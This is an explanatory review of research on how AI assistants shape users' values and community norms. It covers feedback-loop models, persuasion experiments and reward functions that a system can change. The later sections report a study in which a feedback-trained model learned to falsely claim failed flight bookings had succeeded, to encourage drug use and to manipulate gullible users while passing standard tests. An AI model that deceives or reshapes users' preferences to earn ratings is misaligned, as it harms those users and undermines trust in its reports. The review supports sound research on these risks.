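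To test sudden changes, the researchers also moved E by 0.8 in a simulated population of 1,000 users and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the influence was stronger, and much longer when the assistants also updated slowly. After an extreme shock of 1.5, the researchers describe a population with a = 0.5 as trapped, but by their equations it was probably recovering slowly. At the default rates, about 37% of the distance would remain when the run ended after 120 steps, compared with 6% for a = 0.1. They prove that the system always settles again after a shock, provided every rate is above zero. An assistant that never updated would trap its user, who with a = 0.1 would move a third of the way to the new E and stay there.

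One important simplification is that a stays the same however little the user relies on the assistant, even though P affects who does the task. Someone who had almost stopped using the assistant would still feel its full pull. Multiplying a by P fixes this and changes the result for frozen assistants, which now do less lasting harm than slowly updating ones. With a frozen assistant, the user at first falls about 0.4 behind. By then the assistant no longer resembles her, so she uses it less, its pull weakens, and she ends up only 0.04 behind, the same as with no assistant. With a slowly updating assistant, she stays about 0.37 behind permanently, because it remains similar enough for her to keep using it.

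The result that influence always hurts also depends on the assumption that the assistant can only pull the user towards her past. A real assistant might also tell her things she didn't know. If the default assistant also doubled her rate of learning, to w = 0.1, her lag would fall back to 0.04. Tomašev and colleagues examine the opposite possibility, in which the assistant filters what she learns about the world. If half of what she learns reflects the assistant's picture of her instead of E, her lag rises to 0.18. Experiments would have to determine whether assistants mostly inform people or mostly confirm their views.

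### Lag without a best set of values

The model assumes that at every moment there is a best set of values, E, whether or not anyone holds it. This may be reasonable for some norms. For example, a village whose river has begun to flood needs new rules about where to build, and its residents can be slow to adopt them. But it's hard to see what E would be for affiliate links. The forum could permit or forbid them, and on most versions of the community view, nothing outside the forum's practice makes either choice the one members ought to have reached by now.

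Tomašev and colleagues say they make no prescriptive ethical claims, and they acknowledge that the model cannot be used to distinguish useful change from harmful change. If E moved towards weaker protection of human rights, an assistant that held people to their old values might do some good, but this would count as error in the model.

The model also leaves out correction. Users affect one another only by moving towards their neighbours' average, and the paper proves that this has no effect on the population's average when everyone faces the same E. Users never give reasons or treat anyone else's conduct as wrong. Supporters of the community view would say that the model omits the process by which norms change.

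One extension comes closer to a real community. E moves towards the population's average values at a rate k, as laws and institutions do, while some outside force also pushes it along. Slow assistants then delay the institutions as well as the users. To describe a community that answers only to itself, one can remove the outside force and let E stand for the forum's official rules. If V₀, M₀ and E₀ are the starting positions, members, assistants and rules all end up at

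(V₀ + (a/r)M₀ + (w/k)E₀) / (1 + a/r + w/k)

which is a weighted average of where they began. Suppose the members have just changed their minds and moved from 0 to 1, while the rules and the assistants' records are still at 0, and let k = w. Without any influence from assistants, members and rules would meet halfway, at 0.5. With the default assistants they meet at 0.33, and with the slow ones at 0.08. If the assistants are frozen, the members go all the way back to 0, and their change of mind leaves no trace.

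In this version, there is no best set of values, so nobody can lag behind it. The assistants' old records still influence what the norm becomes, and the more slowly the assistants update, the more influence those records have. A finitist would have to accept the result as the forum's norm, since members now follow it. She could still object that the members had less say in it than they thought.

"Lag" could instead mean the distance between where people are and where they would have been without the assistant. At the default settings, that distance is 0.04, half the user's total lag. Unlike E, it can be estimated by giving the assistant to some people and not to others. But the path without the assistant isn't necessarily the right one. If an assistant persuaded the moderators to treat newcomers fairly, the forum would move away from that path, and most people would call this an improvement.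 The comparison also becomes harder once nearly everyone uses an assistant.

*DeliberationBench* (2026) uses another standard, the deliberative poll, in which people give their opinions before and after learning about an issue and discussing it. In a randomised experiment, participants exchange between two and ten messages with a language model about proposals from earlier polls. The researchers then check whether their views change as the poll participants' views did. Using this standard requires confidence that deliberation tends to improve opinions, but not a best set of values.

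### Echoes counted as evidence

People may also mistake an assistant's agreement for independent support. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group of people who repeatedly measure an unknown quantity with random error. Each person reports her current estimate to an AI system, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. Everyone then combines that result with their own measurements. They don't account for their earlier reports already being included in the system's answer, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

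Let λ₁ be the weight that the system gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the system's answer, where 1 means taking a stated estimate at face value. With N − 1 people and one system, the group has no chance of settling on the right answer if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Above this threshold, confidence based on echoes grows exponentially while confidence based on new measurements grows only linearly, so new measurements never correct the first few errors. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold when both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that larger groups don't automatically cross it, because people tend to give each source less weight in a large crowd.

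Suppose moderators delete a few borderline reviews, an AI assistant learns from the deletions, and the moderators then ask it about the next borderline review. When it recommends deletion, they may feel that a second opinion has confirmed their judgment, even though the recommendation is based on their own earlier decisions.

To see how this might work in language, Qiu and colleagues had 100 simulated people, played by GPT-4.1-Nano, discuss four contentious topics from Reddit. In each round, an "authority" played by the same model read everyone's beliefs and broadcast a summary, and the people then revised their beliefs. On all four topics, opinions clustered near one extreme. But the researchers had told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence, so these runs mostly illustrate the theory.

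They also looked for the effect in WildChat, a year of real conversations between ChatGPT and 167,062 people who used it through a website. They arranged the concepts that users mentioned in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. The trend in diversity turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

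Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. Another analysis followed the most active users individually. All six of its measures suggested that version changes reduced diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Even a clear drop would not show that a feedback loop caused it. New versions differ from old ones in many ways besides their newer human data, and people may have found new uses for them. What users type is also an imperfect guide to what they value. Someone can start using a chatbot for tax questions without narrowing her moral outlook. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

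An assistant can influence a community without advising anyone, if members use it to polish their posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues study this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), where people respond to one another's AI-edited messages and not to the opinions behind them. Take a simple case in which opinions about commercial posts run from 0 (lenient) to 1 (strict) and start with an average of 0.5. Members give 80% of the weight to what they read and 20% to their original opinion, and the assistant moves every post a tenth of the way towards 1. The average opinion x then settles where

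x = 0.8(0.9x + 0.1) + 0.2 × 0.5

which gives about 0.64. The assistant's edit makes an average post only 0.05 stricter, but opinion moves by 0.14, because readers write stricter posts themselves and the assistant then edits those too.

### How much chatbots change people's minds

In all these models, the strength of influence is an assumption. Researchers have tried to measure it in experiments, and the results depend heavily on how people come to discuss the subject.

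Writing assistants were among the first systems researchers tested for this influence. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen without anyone feeling pushed. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw.

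Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied moral judgments directly. Fifty-three participants in Hong Kong rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of cases that participants hadn't discussed in moral terms barely changed.

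The chatbot argued for leniency whenever a rating was high and for strictness whenever it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move back towards the middle on their own, which could explain some of the change, though Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also say that the effect strengthened over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken right after the conversation.

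The chatbot had much less consistent effects on how severely participants wanted to punish the offender. That matters if norms depend on punishment, as Hadfield thinks. A chatbot could make the forum's members think worse of affiliate links without making them any more likely to report one.

The best evidence about everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Others used an ordinary version and then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued with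 them about basic income, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers estimate that in a ballot on basic income, the hidden persuasion would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

The hidden version had few chances to argue, since only a third of its users had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the site, but 40% of users still never saw basic income mentioned. When Velez and colleagues instead paid participants to discuss social media, a chatbot instructed to present it favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and the effect was still 0.101 three weeks later.

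These results suggest that the default setting in Tomašev and colleagues' model, which gives the assistant twice as much influence as experience, is far too high for most political subjects. The forum's norms may be closer to the social media test. A member who asks an assistant to write a kettle review raises the subject of reviews herself, and does so every time she uses it for the forum.

The experiment also used a chatbot that argues against people's views, whereas the model describes one that keeps people from changing their views. That kind of influence is harder to detect because there is no change to observe. Researchers would have to wait for general opinion to shift and see whether heavy users shifted less.

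There is some evidence that chatbots don't simply confirm people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this convergence but did not reverse it.

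Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned something from the chatbot and allowed for its flattery. People became more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, which is a problem for any model in which an assistant can only pull people back towards their old opinions. The result is less reassuring about diversity, which shrinks when people converge after consulting the same system. If a task has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people converged on it. For the kettle review, they couldn't tell whether members had converged on the better reading of the ban or merely on the chatbot's.

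A fixed set of principles could also make whole communities more alike. In another extension of Tomašev and colleagues' model, the developer's constitution pulls on every assistant, whoever its user is. Suppose two groups' best values are +1 and −1, and the constitution is neutral at 0. If the constitution pulls on the assistants as strongly as their users do, and the other settings keep their default values, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5 even if they never talk to each other. Similarly, two forums with opposite policies on affiliate links might drift towards the same moderate policy because their members use the same chatbot.

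### Rewards that a system can change

So far, influence has been a side effect, but it becomes more worrying if training rewards it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses systems that learn to earn high ratings from people whose standards the systems can change. Such a system can raise its ratings by meeting people's existing standards better, or by changing those standards so that people are easier to please.

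Their main example is Bob, whose system can show him conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing and rates it −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later showing +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will therefore convert him. This happens even if the system reads his ratings correctly and has no other aim, because changing what he likes produces the highest total.

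On the forum, developers might reward a moderation assistant whenever the moderators let its decisions stand. Its reward could rise in the same way whether it predicted their rulings better or nudged them towards a cruder rule that is easier to predict, such as deleting every post with a link.

Developers could respond by ignoring later ratings and serving the preferences people had at the start. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when developers learned his preferences, the system will keep him one, even if he would have come to regret it. Collecting his ratings again later may not help, because by then he will ask for more of the same.

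Serving people's original preferences can also change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he hates the life, but the system keeps encouraging him because his original self would have wanted it to.

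Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose judgment should count, and find a weakness in each.

| Whose judgment counts | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what she thought before the system changed her |
| The person's at the start | Holds her to old views, and can still change her |
| What she would have come to think without the system | Gives up improvements that the system could bring, and can still change her |
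| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves her development as it would have been | May leave the system with almost nothing to do |
| The person's at the next step only | Permits quick tricks such as clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| One privileged set of preferences, such as those she would have after ideal reflection | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every self she could become, all of whom must prefer the system's conduct to its doing nothing | Often allows only doing nothing |

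A frozen corpus resembles the third row, since it holds people to the judgments they made before the cutoff. Continual feedback is closer to the first row, and the extrapolated wishes in Yudkowsky's proposal belong in the seventh. Leaving people's values out of the calculation doesn't avoid the problem in any of these approaches, because the system affects those values whether or not its designers take them into account.

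The mathematics also doesn't distinguish bad influences from good ones. The numbers in Bob's example would be the same if the system were teaching him to love difficult music that he hated at first. Most people would object to the conspiracy theories but not to the music. To explain why, they would have to mention things the ratings leave out, such as whether Bob's new beliefs were true and whether he could have stopped.

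Carroll and colleagues' examples are deliberately tiny, and they show what the best strategy would be, not what real training produces. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested real training on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to tell users it had booked their flights when the booking had failed, and to encourage users who wanted to take drugs. In one setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better ratings later if they did. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made them more likely to go ahead. This setting is the closest match to Bob's case, because the model raised its ratings by changing what the user did next.

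The model also learned to manipulate users who were gullible enough to reward harmful encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of all users. It behaved well with nearly everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no increase in either. Using other language models to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

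Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they concede that the setting with hesitant users was unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows that training can find such strategies when they are rewarded, but not how often real people would reward them. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that user ratings can reward flattery in practice, but it doesn't show that a deployed system has changed people's values to get better ratings.

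Some researchers conclude that developers should manage how preferences change instead of trying to satisfy a fixed set of them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) takes this approach, treating a person's preferences as evolving along with the system's actions and with how it presents information and options. Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence when its user is far from the best values and restores it once the user has caught up. In their simulation this works well, particularly if the assistant also updates faster during the change. But the assistant has to know how far the user is from the best values, and a developer who knew that would hardly need to learn values from users. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signs of that distance.

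A developer can find out how much of the feedback her system has influenced. On the forum, she could pick some disputed posts at random and ask moderators to record a ruling on each one before and after seeing the assistant's recommendation. If the assistant recommends deletion and the share of deletions rises from 40% to 70%, it has changed many of the rulings she was about to train it on. She could train it only on the rulings made beforehand, although moderators who have used it for years will have adopted some of its opinions. The comparison also can't show whether moderators changed their minds because the assistant pointed out something they had missed, so she would have to read their reasons to find out.
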